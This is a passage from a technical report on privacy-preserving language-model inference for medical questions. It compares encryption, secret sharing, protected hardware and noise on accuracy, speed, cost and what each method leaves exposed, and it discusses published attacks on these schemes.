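However, an attacker may not need to find the order. Shuffling moves the numbers but doesn't change their values, so a cloud company with the embedding table could sort the numbers in each row and match them to a word in the table. A low distance correlation doesn't rule this out. The developer can keep the table from the cloud company, but all users of one stored copy of the weights seem to need the same input permutation. If so, a cloud employee who opened an ordinary account could work out the shuffled row for every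 word or word piece in the vocabulary, including the pieces of "porphyria". Even without an account, the employee could count recurring rows, as with HERALD's ciphertexts, until the developer changed the permutation.

Yuan and colleagues assume that the developer and the cloud company don't collude. They also report that no privacy incidents were found during the three months, but an operator who secretly decoded questions would have gone unnoticed.

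### Encrypting only part of the transformer

Some systems protect only the matrix products, because nonlinear steps are slow under secure multi-party computation. The user's device receives the intermediate values in readable form, computes softmax, GELU and normalization itself, and splits the results into shares again. Each nonlinear step then takes two rounds of messages. BERT-large has 24 layers with four such steps each, so these steps take 192 rounds in total, compared with roughly 2,200 for a full pass with FuseFSS.

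The teacher reveals nothing here, because the values on her phone come from her own question. But the provider may reveal its weights, since a user who knows both the input and the output of a matrix product can solve for them. Designers of such systems therefore shuffle the values into a new random order each time before showing them to the user. As with STIP, they argued that there are too many possible orders for anyone to guess the right one.

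Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, got around this without guessing. Suppose a user sends the same text twice and receives (0.902, −0.418, 0.310) the first time and (−0.419, 0.311, 0.901) the second. The order has changed, but the numbers are easy to match. The small differences come from random rounding errors in the protocol, and the attacker needs them because identical values would add no new equations. After enough queries, the attacker puts the results into a common order and solves for the weights. The recovered rows and columns are in a different order from the originals, but the stolen model computes the same outputs.

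On GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, the attack recovered weights that differed from the true ones by 0.0001 to 0.01, for about one dollar in queries. Both models are very small, and Li and colleagues did not attack STIP, where the cloud company, not the user, sees the shuffled values. But their result shows that a huge number of possible orders is not evidence of security.

Among partial encryption methods, FLUTE, published in 2026, has been applied to the largest model. It uses function secret sharing between two parties and handles 70 billion weights, according to Das and colleagues. They exclude it from their record of the largest models under full cryptographic protection, which has been 13 billion weights since 2024, because they consider its guarantee weaker. Partial encryption is appealing at this size because full protection is slow. Das and colleagues project that Sigma, which protects the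 whole computation, would need about 115 seconds per token with 70 billion weights, not counting key preparation. At that rate, the teacher's 200-token answer would take more than six hours.

A security proof for a partly encrypted model can cover only the encrypted part. If the provider can read the values in the open part, it can try to reconstruct the question from them, as in split inference. Placing the open part deep inside the model doesn't necessarily prevent this. Fan, Wang and colleagues cite an earlier attack designed for deep layers. A hospital considering such a system should ask which values stay open and who can read them.

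### Combining protected hardware with noise

*Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CMIF, a design that runs the embedding layer in a protected area of the user's own processor and the other layers on ordinary GPUs. CMIF randomly replaces words with similar ones before the data leaves the device. It treats the rarest 20% of tokens as sensitive and always replaces them. For each sensitive token, it chooses among the 30 nearest neighbors by similarity plus random noise. It replaces each of the other tokens with a probability of 30%.

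The hardware does little for the teacher's privacy, since her question starts out on her own device. It mainly prevents users from seeing the provider's embedding table. The noise protects her, but it has the usual drawbacks of adding noise to words. CMIF never sends a sensitive token unchanged, so if it recognized "porphyria" as sensitive, she would always get an answer about something else.

Yu and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds of extra time per pass, or 29% for Llama2-7B and 38% for Llama3-8B, nearly all of it due to the protected hardware. They ran the client on a server processor with 499 gigabytes of memory, so these timings tell us little about how it would run on a phone. None of their tests used medical text. BERT's accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones fell from 90.5% to between 83% and 84% at privacy budgets of 1 to 3 per word. Older word-replacement methods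 scored 70% to 77%.

The formal guarantee also has a gap. Yu and colleagues' proof of differential privacy assumes that any two sensitive words can have the same replacements, but each word has its own list of 30. If the provider receives a word that is on the list for "porphyria" but not on the list for "asthma", it can rule out "asthma" as the original word, which no finite ε allows.

The rule for sensitive words may also miss the most revealing word. Language models usually break a rare name such as "givosiran" into short pieces that occur in many other words. If those pieces are common enough, CMIF would leave each one unchanged 70% of the time. For a name of four pieces, the provider would receive the whole drug name in about one question out of four.

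## How accurate encrypted models are on medical tasks

Nobody appears to have tested an encrypted language model on open-ended questions from patients. One obstacle is time. The best-known test for such answers is HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, each with a scoring rubric written by physicians. At the speed Park and colleagues report for encrypted Llama-2-7B, writing a 200-token answer to each conversation would take eight GPUs more than a year.

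Any estimate for the teacher's answer therefore has to combine three losses that researchers have studied separately. Encrypted arithmetic introduces small numerical errors. Engineers sometimes alter a model so that it runs faster under encryption. They also choose a smaller model, because a large one would take too long, and this probably costs far more accuracy than the other two. (Protected hardware avoids all three losses. Noise does its damage earlier, by changing the question.)

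### Numerical errors

When a language model always picks the token with the highest score, a small error changes its choice only if two candidates are almost tied. Suppose the unencrypted model gives "yes" a score of 5.00 and "possibly" 4.90. An error of 0.01 leaves "yes" ahead. If the scores were 5.000 and 4.999, the same error could put "possibly" first, which might change everything after it.

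Classifiers lose very little accuracy when they run under encryption. Huang and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which BERT-base lost 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of accuracy under the homomorphic system NEXUS, or two to four more mistakes per 1,000 texts. The loss was negligible with Sigma, which uses secure multi-party computation.

For models that write text, researchers mostly report perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gives the actual next token a geometric mean probability of one in ten over a text. Park and colleagues set an error budget by adding CKKS-like rounding and noise to unencrypted models and recording the perplexity at each level of precision.

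| Precision | Size of error | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 16-bit arithmetic | – | 5.49 | 6.13 |
| 12 bits | 0.0002 | 5.49 | 6.13 |
| 11 bits | 0.0005 | 5.49 | 6.14 |
| 10 bits | 0.001 | 5.49 | 6.15 |
| 9 bits | 0.002 | 5.51 | 6.33 |

They chose 12 bits, the lowest precision at which neither model got worse.

This simulation may be too optimistic. Fan and colleagues, who built Themis, put their actual polynomials into an unencrypted Llama-3-8B. Its perplexity rose from 12.67 to 12.79, and the average probability of the correct token fell from 7.9% to 7.8%. The loss is small, but it occurred even though the polynomials stayed within the 12-bit budget. Both perplexities are much higher than those in the table, probably because each 128-token sample gave the model little context.

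Fan and colleagues also tried looser polynomials, which did no worse. They had set the looser limits using random errors that raised perplexity by at most 0.001. The real polynomials raised it more than 100 times as much, possibly because random errors partly cancel out, whereas a polynomial makes the same error whenever it receives the same input.

None of these perplexities comes from an encrypted run. The Themis paper has placeholders where the encrypted perplexity should be. Its only end-to-end check used one 128-token text, and all three encrypted runs produced the expected next token.

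Encryption itself probably adds little error. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) ran the matrix products of a small DNA model under CKKS and let the data's owner compute softmax, GELU and normalization exactly. The gap between the model's final scores differed from the unencrypted result by less than one part in 100 million. A system that does everything on the server also has to bootstrap, which is less precise. Fan and colleagues measured bootstrapping errors of about 0.0001, well below the error from their polynomial approximations.

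A small increase in perplexity can hide a serious mistake, because perplexity is averaged over many tokens. Fan and colleagues measured it over 1,016 tokens of Wikipedia text. An increase of 0.12 could come from a tiny loss on every token or from just two tokens becoming 100 times less likely. The increase would be the same size even if one of those two tokens were a drug name or a digit in a dose.

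Al Badawi and colleagues tested CKKS approximations of unmodified models on actual tasks and found that accuracy stayed high, from the smallest BERT up to Llama-3-8B. Their software so far runs only the two smallest BERT models encrypted, so the Llama result presumably comes from running the approximations without encryption.

Researchers could use the same shortcut for medicine by replacing a model's nonlinear functions with polynomials and running it without encryption on ordinary hardware. The model could answer all of HealthBench in a reasonable time. Its score would reflect most of the numerical error in an encrypted model, but not the small part that encryption itself adds.

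### Questions outside the expected range

The polynomials are accurate only for inputs within a range that engineers measure on sample texts, and can be far off outside it. For example, 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 is close to e^*x* near zero, giving 0.625 at −0.5, where the true value is 0.607. At −4 it gives 5, and the true value is 0.018.

If softmax is applied to two tokens whose scores, after subtracting the larger from both, are 0 and −4, they should receive 98% and 2% of the attention. With this polynomial they receive 17% and 83%, so the model attends mainly to the wrong token, and the error carries into every later layer. Real systems use polynomials of higher degree, which are far more accurate inside the range, but their errors usually grow even faster outside it.

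Values that are too large for bootstrapping do less harm. If β is the largest value that the engineers expected and *x* is a larger one that actually occurs, Park and colleagues put the loss of precision at

log₂ β + 2 log₂(*x*/β) bits.

With β = 6, a value of 6 loses 2.6 bits of precision and a value of 12 loses 4.6, so a moderate excess makes the result less precise but doesn't ruin it. Park and colleagues therefore use cautious ranges for the polynomials but base the bootstrapping range on the largest values they measured.

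How often a medical question would leave the range is unknown. The similarity that Fan and colleagues found between encyclopedia articles and web text is little help in estimating this, because they compared the 99th percentile, the level that one value in 100 exceeds, and the values that break a polynomial are much rarer. Clinical notes also contain strings of abbreviations and laboratory results that are uncommon in both kinds of text.

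A provider could reduce this risk before launch by running published case reports through the unencrypted model and recording the extreme values. The problem mostly affects CKKS. Servers that compute on secret shares can compare numbers, so a system like PUMA selects the right formula for both large and small inputs.

### Changes to the model

Das and colleagues sorted their 62 systems by how faithfully each reproduces the original model. They classed 40 as approximate, 14 as modified and seven as exact, and placed one outside these groups. The boundaries between groups are somewhat blurred. A language model that independently labeled the same papers agreed with their labels on 46 of the 62.

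NEXUS makes a modest change to softmax. Like Themis, it subtracts a constant from the scores instead of the largest score in each row. When polynomials approximate softmax, this can cause errors if the constant is far from the true maximum. The 0.2 to 0.4 points that BERT-base lost include the effect of this change, which nobody seems to have measured separately.

Other changes replace a function with a different one. In image classifiers, max pooling keeps only the largest value from each small patch of the image. Huang and colleagues followed earlier work in using the patch's average instead, which takes only additions and a multiplication. For a patch with the values 1, 1, 1 and 9, max pooling gives 9 and averaging gives 3. A small bright spot on a medical scan could therefore stand out less, although retraining may partly make up for this.

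A hospital that has already tested the original model would need to repeat the tests on a modified version. A retrained model such as MPCFormer's could match the original on average but still do worse on rare diseases, which have few examples in the training data and in most tests.

The hospital should also be cautious about claims of faster encryption. Das and colleagues found that in 17 of the 62 papers, the reported speedup came mainly from changing the model or the task. No paper's speedup came from better cryptography alone. A fair comparison would measure the faster version's accuracy on the same task as the slower version's.

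### Smaller models

The largest model run under full cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, and the larger homomorphic encryption systems run models with seven or eight billion. Models of this size give noticeably worse answers to health questions than the leading models.

Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *HealthBench-Psych*, selected the 610 HealthBench conversations that concern mental health. The teacher's question might well have qualified, since she has hardly eaten since her husband left. The researchers gave the conversations to 20 models and had three language models grade the answers against the physicians' lists. A score of 0.6 means an answer earned 60% of the available points. The hard subset contains 119 of the conversations. The table shows seven of the models.

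| Model | All 610 conversations | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.627 | 0.408 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.624 | 0.404 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.620 | 0.415 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.512 | 0.221 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.446 | 0.177 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.441 | 0.181 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.176 | 0.000 |

Of the 20 models, only Qwen3-8B has a name that gives a size small enough to run under encryption. It scores 17 to 18 points below the top three models, and on the hard subset it earns less than half as many points as they do. A patient who insists on full encryption today has to accept roughly this loss, so it counts as a drawback of encryption even though the encryption itself doesn't cause it.

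The true gap may be larger, because researchers have mostly encrypted Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are older than Qwen3-8B. A direct test on the hard subset is feasible, since generating 119 encrypted answers of 200 tokens each would take about nine days at the speed Park and colleagues report.

Other benchmarks give similar results. On the mental-health knowledge questions in *MHGraphBench* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.6% and GPT-4.1 scored 70.3%. Qwen2.5-32B, which is much larger than the largest fully protected model, scored 56.1%.

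*PatientAgentBench* (2026) tests assistants that deal directly with patients, on a scale where 3 counts as adequate. The leading models averaged 4.16 to 4.25, and three open models with 80 to 235 billion weights averaged 3.10 to 3.45. On clinical safety, the open models performed adequately in only 56% to 80% of conversations. Even encrypted models ten times larger might therefore not close the gap.

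Medical training may narrow the accuracy gap with less computation than making the model larger. *MedPsy* (2026) reports that its models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights both outscored MedGemma-27B, a much larger medical model, on HealthBench. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), further training raised another model with 4 billion weights from 6.3 to 39.0 points out of 100 on HealthBench's hard conversations. That training rewarded answers for meeting lists of scoring criteria, and HealthBench grades with similar lists, so part of the gain may be stylistic. But the model also improved by 17 points on a difficult general science exam, which suggests that it learned more than style.

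The table covers only mental health, and graders score differently, so we can't conclude that this small model has almost caught up with the leaders in the table. In *MeditronFO* (2026), a different language model graded one system's answers to part of HealthBench, and its score was 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's own. Scores are comparable only when they come from the same grader on the same conversations, as in the table.

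With a model this small, the patient also may not need encryption at all. Eight billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good home computer. If the weights are public, she can get the same answers sooner by running the model herself. Galanopoulos and colleagues make the same point about their DNA model, whose weights anyone can download. Encrypting a small model makes more sense if its owner refuses to release it, for example after spending heavily to train it for medical use.

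### Experiments on health data

Several groups have run encrypted models on health data. The fast models encrypt only a small last step, and the user's computer runs the rest.

Kaur, Cachet and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Text Inference for Health-Misinformation Classification and Semantic Retrieval*, built a classifier that sorts claims about the pandemic into real and fake. It got 97.1% of 1,081 test items right, with or without encryption. Labeling every item real would have scored 83%. Encrypting the input, computing the result and decrypting it took 0.12 seconds on a laptop.

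Only a small part of this classifier's computation is done on encrypted data. The user's device runs two language models and a word count to turn the text into 1,324 numbers, then encrypts them. The server multiplies each encrypted number by a weight and adds the products, and the device decrypts the sum and converts it into a probability. Accuracy stayed the same because the server needs no polynomial approximations or bootstrapping.

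Kaur and colleagues used a similar method to search 7,128 stored texts with an encrypted query. The search took 5.2 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds without encryption. Such a search could help a hospital whose choice of guideline would otherwise reveal the diagnosis. The teacher's phone could find the porphyria guideline without revealing the query to the server, but it would still have to download the guideline without revealing which one it was. Kaur and colleagues tested match quality only on pairs of general sentences, so the matches might be worse for medical searches.

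A similar shortcut works for medical images. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI* (2025) describes a system for classifying microscope images of tissue. A vision transformer, the equivalent of a language model for images, condenses each image into 768 numbers before encryption. The server classifies the encrypted numbers in 66 milliseconds per image, compared with 1.8 milliseconds without encryption. The system was 90.0% accurate, slightly below the unencrypted version.

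Text classification is much less accurate when the model processes ciphertexts as if they were words. When Sheth and colleagues encrypted every word of clinical texts with HERALD, accuracy fell sharply, though the best classifier had reached only 64% on the unencrypted texts. Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem because the model still computes with the original numbers, which stay hidden from the server.

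Galanopoulos and colleagues protected all 12 layers of their model, which has 100 million weights and looks for a particular signal in a stretch of 600 DNA letters, represented as 103 tokens. On the single input they tested, the encrypted model gave the same label as the original after one hour and 51 minutes on one GPU. The data owner had to stay connected throughout, because the server sent back intermediate results for each nonlinear step. A version that ran without the data owner's involvement completed one layer, but the full model required more than the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory.

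HealthAgent comes closest to an assistant the teacher could use. In *Privacy-Preserving LLM Agent for Multi-modal Health Monitoring*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a language model that takes a health question and sensor data and passes parts of the work to specialized models, all under homomorphic encryption. If she asked whether her sleep had worsened since she began her injections, it might send her watch's recordings to a sleep model and compare the months before and after.

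Xie and colleagues report that HealthAgent has a delay of 10 seconds and 95% accuracy in task decomposition, which means dividing a request into steps. A system could choose the right steps every time and still misread the sensor data or give bad advice. The delay is surprisingly short, given that encrypted Llama models take longer than that just to process a 128-token question, even on eight GPUs. HealthAgent may use a much smaller language model, or run less of its computation under encryption than a system like Themis.

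## Speed, data traffic and cost compared

HealthAgent's time of 10 seconds is hard to compare with the minutes and hours that other encrypted systems take, because each research group times its own software on its own machines. Huang and colleagues avoided this by running three methods on identical computers, each with one A6000, a workstation GPU. They tested secret sharing with conversion to binary shares (a tuned version of CrypTen), function secret sharing (Sigma) and homomorphic encryption (NEXUS).

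### Three methods on the same hardware

The table gives the time in seconds for BERT-base to classify one input of 128 tokens. "Online" counts only the time spent after the question arrives. "Total" adds the time to make and deliver the one-use keys and random numbers.

| Connection between the servers | Binary conversion, online | Binary conversion, total | Function secret sharing, online | Function secret sharing, total | Homomorphic encryption |
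|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local network, 1 GB/s | 8.2 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 24 | 149 |
| 70 ms round trip, 70 MB/s | 232 | 243 | 47 | 301 | 149 |
| 70 ms round trip, 1 GB/s | 186 | 187 | 34 | 55 | 149 |
| 70 ms round trip, 50 GB/s | 182 | 183 | 33 | 38 | 149 |

On a local network, both kinds of secret sharing are by far the fastest. Over a long distance at 1 GB/s, function secret sharing takes 34 seconds if the keys are ready and 55 if they aren't. Homomorphic encryption is slower, and binary conversion is slowest. A connection 50 times as fast cuts function secret sharing's online time by only one second, because the servers spend most of that time waiting for messages to cross the distance. Bandwidth matters mainly for the keys, which total about 17 GB per input and take four minutes to send at 70 MB/s.

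Some of these times are calculated. Huang and colleagues ran both servers on one machine and worked out the network delays from the number and size of the messages. Under homomorphic encryption, one of BERT-base's matrix products was too large for the GPU, so they estimated its time from a smaller product.

Larger models also slow homomorphic encryption more than secret sharing. BERT-base has 12 layers to BERT-Tiny's two and does about 55 times as much arithmetic. At 1 GB/s over the long distance, homomorphic encryption took 4 seconds for BERT-Tiny, less than either kind of secret sharing, but 37 times as long for BERT-base. Both kinds of secret sharing took only about six times as long online for BERT-base, in line with the increase in layers. The waiting time in secret sharing depends on the number of sequential steps, while homomorphic encryption makes every multiplication slower.

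Longer inputs have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues tested inputs of up to 512 tokens. When all three methods skipped the search for the largest score in softmax, the time for homomorphic encryption grew fastest. NEXUS always skips this search. When the secret-sharing systems included it, binary conversion slowed down more than function secret sharing, because binary conversion needs more messages for each comparison.

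### Many questions at once

Servers that compute on shares can send the messages for many patients in the same round, which spreads the network delay across them. With 128 inputs in a batch, over the long-distance connection at 1 GB/s, function secret sharing processed 0.44 inputs per second in the online phase, or one every 2.3 seconds on average. Each patient would still wait almost five minutes for the whole batch to finish.

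Batching also changes which method is faster. Once the servers have used up their stock of keys, function secret sharing processes only one input every 24 seconds. Binary conversion processes one every 7 seconds, including preparation, because it has far less to prepare. Function secret sharing therefore suits occasional questions with time to make keys in between, while binary conversion is better for a constant stream.

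Running out of keys can slow a service abruptly. In a test with a small image classifier on the 70 MB/s connection, function secret sharing slowed from about six inputs per second to 0.4 when the keys ran out. When the stock of keys was too small, jobs waited more than 300 seconds for new ones. A service for patients could have the same problem during a morning rush.

Homomorphic encryption ran one input at a time in these tests, because a single one already filled the GPU's memory.

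### Memory, electricity and money

For BERT-base, binary conversion needed 4 GB of GPU memory, and function secret sharing needed 1.8 GB plus space for its keys. A slow disk can cancel out much of the benefit of preparing keys in advance, but an array of fast drives solves this. When the servers read keys at 1 GB/s, a single input took 47% longer online, and batches ran at 12% of their normal online rate.

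Huang and colleagues estimate that the largest layer of BERT-base would need 112 gigabytes of GPU memory with NEXUS, which uses homomorphic encryption. Other homomorphic encryption systems can need less. Fan and colleagues ran the much larger Llama-3-8B in about 63 gigabytes with Themis.

Binary conversion used the least electricity in every test. Homomorphic encryption usually used the most, but function secret sharing used more on the slowest connection. With small models, up to half the energy for binary conversion went to processors waiting for messages. These figures exclude the electricity used by the long-distance network, which Huang and colleagues put at about 850 joules per gigabyte. At that rate, sending 17 gigabytes of keys would take about 14 kilojoules, while a GPU computing on ciphertexts for 149 seconds at 250 watts uses about 37 kilojoules.

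Cost follows a different pattern because cloud companies charge for data by volume. At Amazon's rate of two cents per gigabyte for fast dedicated lines, the keys for one BERT-base input cost 34 cents to send. Homomorphic encryption costs about 15 cents, since a machine with one GPU rents for roughly a tenth of a cent per second. Binary conversion was often cheaper than function secret sharing and sometimes cheaper than homomorphic encryption. An operator can prepare keys at night to save the patient time, but still has to pay to send them.

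### Faster encryption software

Homomorphic encryption has become much faster since these tests. You et al. ran BERT-base with TurboFHE in 24.6 seconds on one A100, 15.0 seconds on one H100 and 26.9 seconds on one RTX 4090, a gaming card. All three times are shorter than the 34 seconds that function secret sharing took over the long distance.

TurboFHE ran on different chips, so the times aren't directly comparable, but a faster chip would hardly help function secret sharing here. On a local network with the same bandwidth, function secret sharing took 2.3 seconds, so about 32 of the 34 seconds were spent waiting on the network. For a single question between distant servers, homomorphic encryption is probably now the faster method, at least for a model of this size. On a local network it is still slower, since TurboFHE takes 4.9 seconds even on eight H100s.

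Secret sharing keeps its advantage with large batches. One A100 running TurboFHE processes about 0.04 inputs per second, the same as function secret sharing over the long-distance network at 1 GB/s when it generates keys during the run. Binary conversion is more than three times as fast, and function secret sharing with keys generated in advance is about ten times as fast. Huang and colleagues projected that, with batches of 128, homomorphic encryption would still not match the online speed of function secret sharing even if computers improved 100 times as much as networks.

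Encrypted systems can also process inputs in batches. *Terrazzo* (Shokri and Tsoutsos, 2026) reports 7.04 seconds per input for BERT-base on an RTX 5090, averaged over a batch of 256. That equals the rate of binary conversion in the long-distance test, but the full batch takes half an hour. On an A100, the system took 30 seconds per input, which is slower than TurboFHE processing inputs one at a time.

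### One comparable pair among 1,891

Outside a shared test like this, almost no two published results are directly comparable. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs that can be formed from their 62 systems. To pass, two papers had to agree on seven points:

- what they protect, the question or the weights or both
- what kind of attacker they assume, and how many parties compute
- whether the model classifies text or writes it
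- how closely the protected model follows the original
- which costs they count
- whether the times are averages over a batch
- what kind of network they use

Both papers also had to report enough detail to check all this.

Only 395 pairs ran the same kind of task. Of these, 277 also had the same fidelity to the original model, and 58 of those had the same protection, attacker and cost accounting. Only one pair, NEXUS and a 2026 system called Euston, passed the remaining checks. The Euston paper compares its system with a version of NEXUS rebuilt for that purpose. Even in this pair, only one paper includes the work on the user's own device in the total time.

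Researchers often compare the times of two hybrid systems, BOLT and BumbleBee, on BERT-base. The comparison is unreliable because of gaps in reporting, not because the results conflict. BOLT doesn't say whether its times are batch averages, and BumbleBee reports the number of message rounds only for separate parts of the computation.

Das and colleagues assigned the categories by hand, and a stricter or more generous reader might sort some systems differently, but the result doesn't depend much on this. Even if every missing detail counts as a match, 93 pairs pass, which is less than 5%. The most common obstacle is a real difference in protection. In 1,422 pairs, the two systems assume different attackers or arrangements of parties.

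A hospital shouldn't choose a system on reported speed alone. A protocol that relies on a third server for help may well be faster than one that doesn't, but the hospital has to find a third server it can trust.

### Estimating the cost of larger models

The record for the largest model under full cryptographic protection was 0.34 billion weights in 2022, 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, where it still stands. Some publicly known models have more than a trillion weights. Das and colleagues left out a protected model with 16.4 billion weights because it uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token.

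To estimate the cost at larger sizes, they assume a power law,

cost = *a* · *P*^β,

where *P* is the number of weights, *a* is a constant for each system and β sets how fast the cost rises. With β = 1, a model twice as large costs twice as much. With β = 0.72, the value they found for the size of Sigma's keys, it costs 65% more.

Sigma's keys for a model with 13 billion weights take up 419 gigabytes. A 70-billion-weight model is 5.4 times as large. If key size grows with the number of weights to the power of 0.72, its keys would be about 3.4 times as large, or about 1.4 terabytes. The table's figures are for one pass through the model, which Das and colleagues count as one token of the answer.

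| System | Measured, 7 to 13 billion weights | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma, online time | 23–38 s | 115 s | 384 s |
| Sigma, size of keys | 255–419 GB | 1.4 TB | 4.9 TB |
| PUMA | 164 s | 27 min | 2.6 h |
| BumbleBee | 832 s | 2.3 h | 13 h |
| NEXUS, average over 32 questions | 52 s | 7.6 min | 44 min |
| NEXUS, one question | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

Sigma's projection has the best support, because its designers measured several models with 0.12 to 13 billion weights. Das and colleagues tested the method by fitting the curve to the three smaller models and predicting the results for the largest. The predictions were within 8% for time, 3% for data traffic and 6% for key size.

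For the other systems, there was only one large model to extrapolate from, so the shape of the curve is an assumption. Das and colleagues assume that time is proportional to the number of weights. For PUMA, this means multiplying 164 seconds by ten, which gives about 27 minutes per token at 70 billion weights. If β were 0.8 or 1.2 instead of 1, PUMA would take 17 or 43 minutes.

Even a fit that matches the measurements well may be inaccurate for much larger models. A model with 70 billion weights is five times as large as any in the measurements, and one with 405 billion is 31 times as large. Models this large might no longer fit in memory, or might need more bootstrapping or a different ciphertext layout. Das and colleagues therefore claim only the order of magnitude, 1,000 to 100,000 times the cost of ordinary inference.

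The projections for homomorphic encryption also start from an old system, NEXUS. Park and colleagues report 33 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. Multiplying that by ten gives five and a half minutes per token at 70 billion weights, compared with four hours for a single question to NEXUS. Better software has cut the estimate by a factor of about 40, although Park and colleagues also used eight GPUs and NEXUS used four.

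At 70 billion weights, data transfer would keep the systems based on secret sharing slow, however fast the software and computers were. They would exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes per token, which would take 24 to 77 minutes over a connection of 100 megabits per second. Delivering Sigma's keys would take another 20 minutes per token, even on a local network about 100 times as fast.

### How long the teacher would wait

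With the encrypted Llama-2-7B, the teacher would wait 85 seconds for the first token and 33 seconds for each of the other 199, or one hour and 51 minutes in all. Her wait might be somewhat shorter, because in the test each new token also attended to 3,968 public tokens, which her prompt doesn't contain. Attention took about 60% of the time per token.

Adding GPUs hardly speeds up decoding. Based on the times that Park and colleagues give for a single layer, four GPUs would take about two hours and eight minutes to write the same answer, and eight would take about 17 minutes less. At a tenth of a cent per second for each GPU, the rate that Huang and colleagues used, the answer would cost about $31 on four GPUs and $53 on eight.

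In their March slides, Park and colleagues give a time of one second between tokens, but this may cover only one layer of the model. If it covered the whole model, the patient would have her answer in less than four minutes.

PUMA would take about nine hours at 164 seconds per token. That speed was measured with an input of eight tokens, so the teacher's longer question would probably take longer. BumbleBee would take 46 hours at 832 seconds per token and exchange more than a terabyte of data.

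Sigma computes the answer faster, but delivering its keys takes much longer than the computation. It runs each pass of a model with seven billion weights in 23 seconds, so the answer would take an hour and 17 minutes to compute. Each pass also uses up 255 gigabytes of keys, which adds up to 51 terabytes for the answer. Delivering them would take 12 hours on the local network that Das and colleagues assume, and would cost about $1,000 at two cents per gigabyte. These figures may be too high for a chatbot, since they count a full pass for every token. With a protected KV cache, later passes would process only one token each and might need much smaller keys.

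Distance would also slow Sigma down. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the 70-millisecond round trip added about 2.6 seconds for each layer of BERT-base. If each of Llama's 32 layers needed about as many messages as a BERT-base layer, the delay would add 85 seconds to every token and nearly five hours to the answer.

Protected hardware and noise without decoys each add less than a second to the response time. For both, the table uses Asad and Grunseid's times on eight B200 GPUs.

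The rows in the table differ in model, hardware and strength of protection, so they give a rough idea of the wait but can't be used as a ranking.

| Protection | Model and hardware | Time for 200 tokens | Data exchanged | Whom it keeps from reading the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encrypted connection | 229 billion weights, 8 B200 | 3.8 s | A few kilobytes | Anyone tapping the line |
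| Noise added on the phone | The same | Under 5 s | A few kilobytes | The provider, but only as far as the noise hides the words |
| Protected hardware | The same | 4.4 s | A few kilobytes | The provider and the cloud company, unless they break the hardware's protection |
| Function secret sharing (Sigma) | 7 billion weights, GPUs on a local network | 1 h 17 min, plus key delivery | 2.4 TB, plus 51 TB of keys | The provider, if it follows the protocol and the dealer keeps the masks secret |
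| Homomorphic encryption (Park and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B, 8 RTX 4090 | 1 h 51 min | Small, plus several gigabytes of helper keys once | The provider, even if it keeps all the data it receives |
| Secret sharing among three servers (PUMA) | LLaMA-7B, local network | 9 h | 0.4 TB | Each server, if all follow the protocol and no two pool their shares |
| Homomorphic encryption with secret sharing (BumbleBee) | 7 billion weights, ordinary processors | 46 h | 1.1 TB | The provider, if it follows the protocol |

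Yaluhin points to two requirements that running times also leave out: the work some designs leave to the user's device and the special software a provider needs to serve the model. A provider can run its usual serving software in protected hardware, but it would have to build and maintain a separate system for encrypted questions.

The table understates how much cryptography slows a model down, because the models in the three fast rows are more than 30 times as large as the others. In protected hardware, a model with nine billion weights generates 200 tokens in about 1.4 seconds. The encrypted Llama-2-7B takes almost 5,000 times as long, close to the roughly 10,000-fold slowdown that Al Badawi and colleagues found across encrypted systems.

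## What each method leaves exposed and what health law still requires

The provider of the encrypted Llama-2-7B can't read the teacher's question, but it learns when she asked, how many tokens she sent and how long the answer was. Over several months it also learns how often she writes. If her questions cluster around the same date each month, the pattern would be consistent with a monthly injection.

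The patient's phone can hide the length of a question by padding it to a fixed size, such as 128 tokens. A 40-token question then takes as much computation as a 128-token one. Padding the answer adds more time. At 33 seconds per token, her 200-token answer would take an hour and 50 minutes longer if the phone kept requesting tokens until it had 400. A relay run by another company can hide her internet address, but it doesn't hide her identity if she has logged in.

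| Protection | What the provider still learns | What would expose the question itself |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added on the phone | The noised text, its length and the time | A good guess from context, or several noised versions of the same question |
| Protected hardware | The time and rough length | A successful attack on the chip or its attestation, or a leak in the attested software |
| Secret sharing | The time and number of tokens | Servers that pool their shares, or a dealer that passes on the masks |
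| Homomorphic encryption | The time and number of tokens | Theft of the key from the phone, or careless sharing of decrypted results |
| Protection of only part of the model | The time, the length and all values left open | Reconstruction from the open values |

### What the network traffic reveals

Someone who intercepts the encrypted traffic can also learn the length of each token in a chatbot's answer. Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model has produced it. TLS hides the text, but each encrypted message is longer than the original by a constant number of bytes. If that constant is 100 bytes, tokens of three, eight and six letters produce messages of 103, 108 and 106 bytes.

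In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how well the sizes and timing of encrypted messages reveal the topic of a question. They sent 28 commercial models 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, each up to 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognize the topic from these patterns. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure that combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of target conversations found).

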